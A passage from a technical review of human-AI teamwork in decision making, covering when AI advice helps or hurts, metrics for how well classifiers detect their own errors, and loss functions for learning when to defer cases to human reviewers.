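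where $T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$. The term $2\lambda\tau_A/T^2$ is the cost of the overlap. It disappears when the person and the AI share no clues.

Advice from even a weak AI improves on the person alone if less than half of the AI's clues are shared. If more than half are shared, a weak AI's advice makes the person do worse, and advice helps only when $\tau_A$ exceeds $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$. Above a second, higher threshold, the AI alone does better than the person it advises. The table gives both thresholds for $\tau_0=\tau_H=1$, so an AI with a precision of 1 is as well informed as the person.

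| Overlap | The advised person is best when the AI's precision is | The AI alone is best when its precision is |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 3.11 | above 3.11 |
| 45% | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | between 0.68 and 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | never | above 1 |

Once the AI is strong enough, therefore, involving the person makes decisions worse. This happens with a weaker AI if the person knows little that the AI doesn't. The harm comes entirely from double-counting. Amin and colleagues also prove that if the person weighed the two sources correctly, automation would never be the best choice, because the person would still add information missing from the AI's clues.

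They argue that better models will not reduce the overlap by themselves. If a new model draws more clues from the same pool, such as medical records, the person will already know roughly the same proportion of them. The overlap would change if the AI had a new kind of data, or if the person had information the AI can't observe.

The model does not allow for deferral, because it assumes the person and the AI are equally precise on every case. When precision and overlap vary between types of case, the same reasoning favours dividing the work, with the person deciding the types that depend on information the AI lacks.

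### When nobody knows how good the AI is

To weigh advice correctly, a person has to know how good it is, and with a new model or task nobody may know yet. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person can still be sure of benefiting from advice whose quality is unknown.

If the AI's quality is known, any new information in its answers can improve the person's estimate. Byun and Wilder instead suppose that the person knows only a lower limit, $\delta>0$, on the covariance between the AI's answers and the truth. If the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, the person can still use the AI in a way that is guaranteed to reduce the expected squared error. They take the part of the AI's answer that their own answer doesn't predict, and adjust their estimate cautiously in that direction.

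With positively correlated errors, the guarantee is harder to get. Let $\gamma$ be the largest covariance that the two errors might have, $\phi_H$ the person's estimate and $\theta$ the truth. A guaranteed improvement then exists only if

$$\gamma<\delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H\mid\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

The fraction is the share of variation in the person's estimates that is noise. The more the person and the AI make the same mistakes, the better the AI must be, or the worse the person must be, before the AI is sure to help.

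Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. For forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, it was 0.22. The events probably account for part of the 0.96, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

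Different prompts did not reliably fix this. Asking the model to predict and correct human errors raised the ForecastBench correlation to 0.995. Asking it to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the survey experiments, the only negative value among the eight alternatives. Even in that case, adding the AI's forecasts cut the squared error by only about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone, partly because the contrarian AI was much less accurate than the people.

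Deferral can help even when this condition fails, because the condition concerns a guarantee for someone who has no record of the AI's performance. A hospital with enough past cases to train a rejector like CoDoC can gain from deferral even if its clinicians' errors are positively correlated with the AI's.

### Handing over cases compared with giving advice

If people misuse an AI's advice, it may be better to assign each case to either the person or the AI than to show people the advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, reached that conclusion from an experiment with professional radiologists. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance,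 but the predictions did not.

The AI was accurate enough to help. It did better than roughly three-quarters of the radiologists, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, which summarizes a discussion with Moehring. Agarwal and colleagues traced the missing gain to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which fits the many times clinicians rejected good advice in the seven clinical studies. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves, the same double-counting that Amin and colleagues build into their model. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

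Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for such a division of labour in a commentary, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

The gain also depends on who delegates. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues ran classification experiments with an AI that was more accurate than the participants. The team outperformed the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to hand to people, but not when people chose which cases to hand to the AI. Participants could have matched the AI by handing over everything, so to beat it they had to keep the cases they would classify better than it would. That requires knowing which of one's own answers to trust, and the AI was evidently better at judging its answers than the participants were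 at judging theirs.

A more recent test found much less to gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues put questions on science, long texts, factual research and AI deception to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. They used part of the data to set their deferral rules and tested the rules on the other 952 questions. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, and a majority vote of three people was right on 49.9%. Deferring to people when the AI's confidence was low raised the score to 69.2%. The best rule reached 69.3%, but it also used the people's confidence, so people had to answer every question, including those where the rule then used the AI's answer.

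People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, which is the most that deferring to people could have gained. Even the best rule realized less than 5% of that ideal benefit, or about four questions, which is far too few to rule out luck. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have been right on more of the questions the AI got wrong.

The researchers then compared deferral with advice on questions where the AI was least confident. To give advice, they showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The table gives the results for the 122 test questions, again by majority vote. It shows the best of the three threshold rules tested for each kind of deferral.

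| Who decides | Right answers out of 122 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 43 |
| AI alone | 46 |
| People with advice | 47 |
| AI, with deferral to people without advice | 51 |
| AI, with deferral to people with advice | 50 |
| Hindsight oracle (AI or people without advice) | 65 |

Deferral to people without advice did best, gaining 5 of a possible 19 additional right answers, or 26% of the ideal benefit. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant, and picking the best rule after the test inflates the result for deferral. A rule that used only the AI's confidence got 49 right.

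The AI's advice raised individual accuracy by 17 points on questions that the AI got right, but by only 5 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it got wrong, where the team most needed an independent opinion. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They relied on the AI too much, whereas the radiologists had relied on it too little. Deferral without advice avoids both mistakes, though knowing that the AI has deferred a case may still change how a reviewer works.

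### What deferral leaves out

Deferral can't combine what the person and the AI know, as the coin-flip task showed. The contextual information that helped the radiologists would go unused on every scan the AI didn't defer.

Amin and colleagues give an example in which this loss is decisive. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and they use independent evidence. If only one of them examines the patient, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. Positive results from both raise the chance to 83%. A system that asks only one of them per patient never gets the second result, however well it chooses whom to ask.

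Clinicians with advice also sometimes reached answers that neither they nor the AI had originally given. In the colorectal study, they corrected 245 of the 1,371 cases that both they and the AI had at first got wrong, but they also changed 173 answers that both had got right, for a net gain of 72 in 10,580 decisions. It isn't clear that the AI's advice produced even that gain. The diagnoses were yes-or-no, so the clinicians had changed their minds after the AI agreed with them, and a second look at the video may have helped more than the advice.

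People and AI can also divide the work within a case. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones, pass the parts it was unsure of to people, and assemble the final answer. On 20 questions that required looking up facts, this method got 11 right, compared with 9 for people working alone and 6 for the AI alone. On 17 conversations where the task was to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, it got none right, compared with 9 for people working alone. For one conversation in which an assistant tried to get a user to click a malicious link, the model wrote ten questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

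## How well do classifiers pick out their own errors?

A rejector with no data on the reviewer can only look for cases the model is likely to get wrong, so its benefit depends on whether wrong answers score lower than right ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking and tried to identify the causes.

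### The selective classification gap

Their ideal is the error oracle, which defers every wrong answer before any right one. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on all cases and $c$ the coverage. If coverage is no higher than $a$, the oracle can keep right answers only. At higher coverage it runs out of right answers and has to keep some wrong ones. Its accuracy on the kept cases is therefore

$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 0<c\le a\\[2pt] a/c & \text{if } a<c\le 1\end{cases}$$

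The *selective classification gap* is the difference between this and the real system's accuracy on the cases it keeps, $\mathrm{acc}_c$:

$$\Delta(c)=\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c)-\mathrm{acc}_c$$

In the 1,000-case example, the AI is right on 850 cases and on 740 of the 800 it keeps, or 92.5%. The oracle would keep 800 right answers, so the gap is 7.5 percentage points. Keeping 800 answers at random would give 85% and a gap of 15 points, so deferring by confidence score halves the gap. At 90% coverage, even the oracle would reach only 850 out of 900, or 94.4%.

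The gap measures how well the classifier detects its own errors but doesn't account for the reviewer, so a team with a smaller gap can make more errors. In the melanoma example, the gap is 5.7 points when the classifier defers the 100 lesions without pigment and 7.9 points when it defers 100 faintly pigmented ones, but the team makes 20 fewer errors in the second case.

### Averaging over thresholds

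The gap changes with the threshold. To compare confidence scores without choosing one, researchers often average the gap over all levels of coverage. The result is the *excess area under the risk–coverage curve*, or E-AURC, which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed in 2019:

$$\text{E-AURC}=\int_0^1 \Delta(c)\,dc$$

A perfect ranking has an E-AURC of zero. With a random ranking, accuracy on the kept cases is $a$ at every coverage, so the E-AURC is $-a\ln a$. This is 0.138 for a model that is right 85% of the time and 0.049 for one that is right 95% of the time. A more accurate model can therefore have a lower E-AURC even if its confidence scores are useless. When comparing models that differ in accuracy, it helps to divide each model's E-AURC by the value for a random ranking at that model's accuracy.

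Traub and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the error rate on kept cases makes sense at a single threshold but should not be averaged over thresholds. The rate is divided by the number of kept cases, which is tiny at low coverage, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. Among 1,000 cases, an error with the highest confidence score adds about 11 times as much to the average as an error ranked 500th.

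They propose to count the kept errors as a share of all cases instead, which gives 6% rather than 7.5% in the 1,000-case example. The area under this curve is the AUGRC (the G stands for "generalized"), and an error with the highest score adds only twice as much to it as one ranked 500th. Traub and colleagues interpret it as the average risk of an undetected failure. It equals the probability that, if one draws two cases at random, the first has a wrong answer and a higher score than the second. This gives

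$$\text{AUGRC}=\frac{(1-a)^2}{2}+a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

where AUROC is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Ranking affects the result only through AUROC, and the term $(1-a)^2/2$ is what remains under a perfect ranking.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of the datasets. A small advantage in E-AURC is therefore weak evidence that one score detects errors better than another.

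### Where the gap comes from

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources:

- *Label noise*: the available information doesn't settle the answer, as when a photograph is too blurred to tell a cat from a dog. Even the best possible classifier gets some of these cases wrong.
- *Model limits*: the model makes errors that the best possible classifier would avoid.
- *Ranking error*: the confidence score puts answers that are likely to be wrong above answers that are likely to be right.
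- *Finite samples*: a small test set makes the measured gap differ from the true one by chance.
- *Optimization and shift*: training stops short of the best parameters, or the cases in use differ from the training cases.

For a yes-or-no question, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that "yes" is right for a case $x$, and $\eta_h(x)$ the probability that the model's answer is right. Let $A_c$ be the set of cases the system keeps at coverage $c$, and $A_c^\star$ the equally large set with the highest $\eta_h$, which a perfect ranking would keep. Label noise and ranking error are then

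$$\varepsilon_{\text{noise}}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max\{\eta,1-\eta\}\mid A_c\big],\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{rank}}=\mathbb{E}[\eta_h\mid A_c^\star]-\mathbb{E}[\eta_h\mid A_c]$$

Their main theorem bounds the true gap from above by the sum of label noise, model limits and ranking error. They define model limits as the average of $|\eta_h-\eta|$ over the kept cases, but the theorem is false under that definition.

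Suppose "yes" is right 40% of the time whatever the case looks like, and the model always answers "yes". Its accuracy is 40%, while the oracle is always right at 40% coverage, so the gap is 60 points. Label noise accounts for 40 points. Ranking error is zero because all cases are alike, and the model-limits term is zero because $\eta_h$ and $\eta$ are both 0.4. The terms therefore sum to 40 points, 20 short of the gap. The model-limits term can also count a correct answer as an error. If "yes" is certainly wrong and the model answers "no", then $\eta_h=1$ and $\eta=0$, which gives a perfect answer the largest possible error.

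The detailed proof in the appendix fails at its first step, because an average accuracy of $a$ does not imply that the model is certain to be right on at least a share $a$ of the cases. In the example, the model is right 40% of the time but is not certain to be right on any case.

Defining model limits as the excess error over the best possible classifier, on the kept cases, repairs the theorem:

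$$\varepsilon_{\text{model}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{\eta,1-\eta\}-\eta_h\mid A_c\big]$$

The best classifier in the example always answers "no" and is right 60% of the time, so this term is 20 points and the sum is exactly 60. The repair works in general because label noise and the new term add up to the model's total error rate on the kept cases, $1-\mathrm{acc}_c$. The gap can't exceed that rate because the oracle's accuracy is at most 100%, and ranking error is never negative.

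But the repaired limit is loose because it counts ranking error twice. A bad ranking already raises the error rate on the kept cases, and the theorem then adds $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$. Calculating label noise and model limits on $A_c^\star$ instead avoids the double counting, and the three terms sum exactly to the gap whenever coverage is at most $a$.

In the melanoma example, a perfect ranking at 70% coverage keeps the 700 strongly pigmented lesions, and the model makes 21 errors on them. A worse ranking might keep 500 of those and all 200 faintly pigmented ones, which would give 45 errors and a gap of 6.4 points. Ranking error accounts for 3.4 of these points, and label noise and model limits for the other 3.0. Adding ranking error to the error rate on the kept cases would give 9.9 points, because it would count ranking error twice.

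### Experiments on noise and model limits

With real data, researchers can rarely separate label noise from model limits, because that requires knowing how well the best possible classifier would do. Rabanser and Papernot therefore varied each one separately and measured how accuracy on the kept cases changed.

To test the effect of label noise, they first used "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, and blurred the crescents into each other. They also used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and selected the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels, based on additional labels that other researchers had collected from people. In both experiments, accuracy on the kept cases was lower when there was more noise. Noise may not be the only reason for this in the photographs, because images that people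 label inconsistently can also be harder for a model in other ways.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis (Rabanser, 2025), reports experiments on model limits that compared a small convolutional network with two much larger networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, the E-AURC (lower is better) was 0.086 for the small network, 0.033 for ResNet-18 and 0.031 for WideResNet-50. On StanfordCars, a set of photographs of 196 types of car, it was 0.176, 0.030 and 0.026. Moving from the small network to ResNet-18 reduced E-AURC far more than any change to the confidence score did in the same experiments. Some of that reduction would have occurred even with random scores, because E-AURC falls as accuracy rises.

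Chance also affects these measurements. The theorem's allowance for chance shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving the allowance takes four times as many cases. In the 1,000-case example, the 95% margin of error on the 92.5% accuracy is about 1.8 points, or about a quarter of a 7.5-point gap. Choosing the threshold on a small sample adds error because actual coverage will differ from the target. With 1,000 cases and a target of 80%, the typical difference is 1.3 points.

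### Why calibration leaves the ranking alone

Developers often try to improve confidence scores by recalibrating them, and they usually measure success by the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, they sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. An ECE of 0.142 means that confidence is off by about 14 percentage points on average.

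A better ECE need not bring better deferral. Let $s(x)$ be the original score, $t$ a threshold and $\varphi$ any strictly increasing function. Then

$$s(x)\ge t\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varphi(s(x))\ge\varphi(t)$$

so the threshold $\varphi(t)$ on the new scores keeps exactly the same cases as $t$ did on the old ones. Accuracy on the kept cases is therefore the same at every coverage, and so are the gap, E-AURC and AUGRC.

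The recalibration function has to be strictly increasing to preserve the order of the scores. Histogram binning, a common form of recalibration, gives every score in a range the same value, so the order within that range is lost. If the threshold falls in that range, the system can only choose among the tied cases at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for this reason.

The most widely used method, *temperature scaling*, is a less simple case. A neural network produces a raw output, called a logit, for each possible answer and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the logits by a constant $T$. If $d_j$ is the distance by which rival answer $j$ trails the top answer, the confidence becomes

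$$s_T(x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

With two possible answers, the case where the top answer has the larger lead has the higher confidence at any temperature. With three or more, changing the temperature can reverse which of two cases has the higher confidence. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, the top answer in the first case leads both others by 1. In the second case, it leads one by 0.1 and the other by 3. At $T=1$, confidence is 57.6% in the first case and 51.2% in the second. At $T=3$, it is 41.1% in the first and 42.8% in the second. Raising the temperature shrinks every lead, and this lowers confidence more in the first case because the top two answers in the second were already nearly tied.

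Two cases will usually swap if they have equal confidence at some temperature between 1 and the chosen $T$. Rabanser and Papernot's argument that such swaps are rare, because ties occur only at isolated temperatures, therefore doesn't hold. Their measurements are better evidence that the effect is small.

### Methods that change the ranking

An *ensemble* can reorder cases much more because it uses information that a single confidence score leaves out. It usually consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and its confidence comes from averaging their probabilities. Suppose one network gives "yes" a probability of 90% in each of two cases. In the first case, four other networks also give "yes" 90%, so the average stays at 90%. In the second, two of those four give "yes" only 10%, so the average falls to 58%. The single network has the same confidence in both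 cases, but the ensemble would defer the second case before the first.

Rabanser and Papernot compared four ways of getting a confidence score on CIFAR-100. The simplest was the highest probability the network gave to any class. The others were the same probability after temperature scaling, an ensemble of five networks, and *self-adaptive training*, which relabels uncertain examples during training and gives the network an extra "abstain" answer. The table shows Rabanser's reported averages over five runs.

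| Confidence score | Small network: E-AURC | ECE | ResNet-18: E-AURC | ECE | WideResNet-50: E-AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

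Temperature scaling removed 94% of the small network's calibration error but left its E-AURC almost unchanged. Ensembles cut E-AURC by 16% to 24%, depending on the network. On StanfordCars, temperature scaling changed E-AURC by no more than 0.001, while ensembles cut it by 10% to 27%. Ensembles, the best of these methods, therefore left roughly three-quarters or more of the original gap, and they took five times as much compute to train and run as one network.

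Part of the improvement may also come from better answers rather than better ranking. An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, and higher accuracy lowers E-AURC. For example, if accuracy rose from 78% to 81%, E-AURC would fall by 12% even with scores that were no better relative to a random ranking.

The same doubt applies to self-adaptive training. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng and colleagues (2023) examined methods that add a separate selection component or an extra abstain output. They concluded that these methods did well because they trained a classifier that generalized better, not because of the added selection mechanism. Selecting by the classifier's ordinary scores worked better than using that mechanism.

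Rabanser and Papernot tested confidence scores more directly by training a small second network to predict, from the internal features of a ResNet-18, which of its answers were wrong. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the classifier contains information about its errors that its confidence score doesn't reflect. On CIFAR-10, the second network gained hardly any advantage over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, it gained a large advantage over the highest probability, with or without temperature scaling, but almost none over self-adaptive training or ensembles. On StanfordCars, it gained an advantage over all of these methods except ensembles.

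The predictor's advantage remained after temperature scaling, so poor ranking by the classifier's confidence is a more likely explanation than better calibration by the predictor. The gap can be large even when a predictor does no better than the classifier's confidence. In the example where "yes" is right 40% of the time, the gap was 60 points, although no predictor could find the errors.

The ranking can sometimes be improved without an ensemble. In *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) looked for better scores that can be computed from a trained classifier's outputs without retraining. They report considerable gains from normalizing the logits, which means dividing each case's logits by a measure of their overall size.

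In theory, the best score is any that ranks cases by the model's true chance of being right. Heng and Soh (2026), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. One compares how common such a case is among the model's right answers with how common it is among its wrong ones, and keeps the cases where this ratio is highest. By Bayes' rule,

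$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{right})}{p(x\mid \text{wrong})}=\frac{\eta_h(x)}{1-\eta_h(x)}\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}$$

The ratio rises with $\eta_h$, so ranking by the ratio gives the same order as ranking by the chance of being right. Heng and Soh show that several existing scores fit this pattern and use it to design new ones. The ratio is hard to estimate because a developer has only a limited number of known errors to learn from.

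### First results for language models

Rabanser and Papernot ran a preliminary version of their experiments on Google's open language models Gemma 3 4B and 12B, which have 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and MMLU, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. The confidence score was the probability of the answer's first token. The last two columns below add a comparison with a random ranking, calculated from the reported accuracies.

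| Test | Model | Accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC with random ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

Rabanser and Papernot correctly conclude that the larger model has a smaller gap. It made fewer errors but was no better at picking them out, and the ratio did not improve on either test. In all four cases, the confidence scores removed about two-thirds of the gap that a random ranking would have left.

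They also split the MMLU questions by how far people and language models agreed on the answers. For the smaller model, E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Random rankings score at most about 0.368, whatever the model's accuracy, so confidence was at best slightly more useful than chance on the noisiest questions, where a user would most want the model to defer. The 0.018 is harder to interpret, because a model that was right 98% of the time would score 0.020 with random confidence.

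Temperature scaling again improved the smaller model's calibration but did not narrow its gap. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved calibration and narrowed the gap. All of these questions had a fixed set of possible answers. For free-form text, researchers have not settled on how to combine the probabilities of a long sequence of tokens into a single score for deciding when to abstain.

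## How much do systems gain by learning where the reviewer is strong?

A confidence score can show where the model is weak but not where the reviewer is strong, so no threshold could match the best rule in the melanoma example. Learning to defer is meant to fix this by training on the reviewer's past answers.

Developers can't train a system to minimize the team's error rate directly. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change to each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters to lower it. A slight change to a parameter usually changes no decisions, so the error rate stays the same and gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust the parameters.

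Other search methods face a deeper difficulty, even for linear models, whose classifier and rejector each draw one flat boundary through the data. Mozannar and colleagues proved that if the problem classes NP and RP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair of boundaries with an error rate clearly below 50%, even when a perfect pair exists. Their proof uses a reviewer who always answers "no". The team then answers "yes" only if the rejector keeps the case and the classifier says "yes", so training the team means finding two boundaries that together enclose the "yes" cases, a problem other researchers had already shown to be hard.

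Developers therefore minimize a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute for the real one.

### One extra output for "defer"

Mozannar and Sontag add one output, "defer", to the classifier's outputs for the possible answers. A function called softmax turns all the raw scores into shares $q$ that add up to 1, and the system takes the action with the largest share. If $y$ is the true answer and $m$ the reviewer's, the loss on one training case is

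$$L_{CE}=-\log q_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term rewards giving a large share to the right answer. The second rewards giving a large share to "defer", but only if the reviewer was right.

Suppose a lesion is malignant and the system gives "benign" 50%, "malignant" 30% and "defer" 20%. If the doctor was right, the loss is $-\ln 0.3-\ln 0.2=2.81$. If the doctor was wrong, only the first term counts and the loss is 1.20. The table shows how far one step of gradient descent would move each raw score, in units of the step size.

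| Output | Current share | Change if the doctor was right | Change if the doctor was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 50% | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Malignant | 30% | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Defer | 20% | +0.6 | −0.2 |

Over many cases that look alike, these changes balance out when

$$q_k=\frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)},\qquad q_{\text{defer}}=\frac{P(m=y\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)}$$

The denominators are equal, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. Deferring in exactly those cases is the best rule. For the faintly pigmented lesions in the melanoma example, the model's answer would get 44% and "defer" 49%, so the system would defer. For those without pigment, the model's answer would get 42% and "defer" 35%, so the system would keep the case.

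### What consistency does and doesn't guarantee

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines a surrogate as *consistent* if pushing it towards its minimum also pushes the real loss towards its minimum. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their softmax surrogate is consistent, but the guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any rule. A limited model can't get everything right, and minimising the surrogate may not lead it to the compromise with the lowest real loss.

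Mozannar and colleagues construct an example with four groups of cases and three possible answers, A, B and C.

| Group | Share of cases | Right answer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | A | Right |
| 2 | 25% | B | Wrong |
| 3 | 12.5% | A | Wrong |
| 4 | 25% | C | Wrong |

The model has four outputs, and each can respond to only one group. The system can be perfect if the model defers group 1 and uses its A output for group 3. But the softmax surrogate penalizes the model for giving the right answer a low share, even on cases the reviewer will decide. It therefore favours using the A output for group 1, where the reviewer is right anyway. The model then guesses on group 3, and the system gets about 8% of all cases wrong. The lowest possible surrogate loss is 1.22 for the perfect system and 0.69 for the flawed one.

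Mozannar and Sontag had noticed the problem and let developers reduce the weight of the first term on cases the reviewer got right. In simulations with linear models, they compared this with a simpler method that trains the classifier alone, trains a second model to predict whether the reviewer will be right, and defers when the second model is more confident. Removing the term on those cases beat the simpler method by 6.4 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1), but keeping it at half or full weight brought no advantage.

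### Repairs to the loss

The softmax surrogate also gives poor estimates of the reviewer's accuracy. It puts the reviewer's chance of being right at $q_{\text{defer}}/(1-q_{\text{defer}})$, which is 150% if the "defer" share is 60%. In 2022, Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with separate yes-or-no estimates, one for each possible answer and one for whether the reviewer will be right. This *one-vs-all* loss is also consistent, and its estimate of the reviewer's accuracy can't exceed 100%. But according to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), when training is less than ideal, the estimates for the answers need not add up to 1 and several may exceed 50%, so the highest one is not a reliable figure to compare with the reviewer's.

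Neither loss solves the four-group problem. Mozannar and colleagues offered two remedies in 2023. The first, for linear models, abandons the surrogate and minimizes the number of training errors exactly. Let $t_i=1$ if the classifier is wrong on case $i$, and $r_i=1$ if the system defers it. The system's own error on the case is then $(1-r_i)\,t_i$, a product that solvers for linear problems can't handle. But because both variables are 0 or 1, the product equals $\max(0,\,t_i-r_i)$, which linear constraints can express:

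$$\min\sum_i\big(\phi_i+r_i\,\mathbb{1}[m_i\neq y_i]\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi_i\ge t_i-r_i,\;\;\phi_i\ge 0$$

Further constraints tie $t_i$ and $r_i$ to the two boundaries, and a developer can cap deferrals by adding one line. The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*. It doesn't contradict the hardness proof because it has no guarantee of running quickly, and its running time grows with the number of training cases. In one simulation with 1,000 cases, the program reached an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method, the softmax surrogate. The lowest possible error rate was 7.5%.

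The second remedy, which reached 17.8% in that simulation, is a new surrogate that also works for neural networks:

$$L_{RS}=-2\log\big(q_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,q_{\text{defer}}\big)$$

When the reviewer was right, this loss treats answering correctly and deferring as equally good. It falls to zero if "defer" gets the whole share, whereas the softmax loss on such a case never goes below 1.39. The perfect system in the four-group example therefore gets the lowest possible loss. Mozannar and colleagues call this *realizable consistency*, meaning that if the chosen type of model can produce a system that makes no errors, minimizing the surrogate finds one. The guarantee does not apply when no perfect system exists, which is usually the case, and gradient descent may still get stuck before reaching the minimum.

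In 2023, researchers did not know whether any loss could be both consistent and realizable-consistent. According to *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026), work from 2025 produced losses that are both, even for systems that choose among several reviewers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) studies such systems. Researchers have also proved bounds on how far the real loss can be from its minimum for a given surrogate loss. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) argues that such bounds are more informative than consistency when they apply to a specific type of model and don't assume infinite data.

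These guarantees can still be loose. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, for their surrogate loss, the team's avoidable error is at most about 2.8 times the square root of the loss's distance above its minimum, if the developer gives each reviewer enough weight. A loss only 0.01 above its minimum would therefore allow up to 28 percentage points of avoidable error.

### More reviewers, new problems

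With several reviewers, the softmax loss gains a term for each one who was right. If six of eight were right, the case has seven times its usual weight in training. Such cases tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where the choice of who decides matters least.

Montreuil and colleagues tested this and later losses on CIFAR-10, with simulated reviewers whose skills largely duplicated one another's. A consistent loss called asymmetric softmax gave a team accuracy of 86.0% with 8 reviewers and 78.3% with 32. A 2025 loss with formal guarantees gave 70.3% regardless of the number of reviewers. An ordinary classifier with no reviewers was more accurate than either team, at about 91%.

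Training with the researchers' own loss reached about 92%, a gain of roughly one point. This loss combines an ordinary classification loss with a separate estimate of whether each reviewer will be right. Apart from any features the two parts share, this is the simpler method that Mozannar and Sontag had set out to beat. They objected that a classifier trained this way can't specialize in the cases the reviewer finds hard, but that matters less when the classifier is powerful enough not to need to.

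Even a system trained with this loss can defer badly. On Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land, five other models served as the reviewers. The classifier and reviewers together were right on 93.4% of cases, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. But the team's own classifier was right on 94.1%, so if the team's figure and its classifier's figure both cover all the test cases, the system would have done better by never deferring.

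### The benchmark with real reviewers

The 2023 benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues compares trained rejectors with a plain confidence threshold chosen to maximize team accuracy on held-out data. The table gives team accuracy for five of the seven methods tested. "Comparison" is the simpler method with two separately trained models. "Real" means the reviewer's answers were recorded from people.

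| Dataset | Reviewer | Threshold | Comparison | Softmax | One-vs-all | Realizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, perfect system exists | Simulated | 88.2% | 91.8% | 89.1% | 91.8% | 97.9% |
| Artificial data, no perfect system | Simulated | 79.7% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, reviewer perfect on 5 of 10 classes | Simulated | 74.7% | 62.1% | 78.5% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
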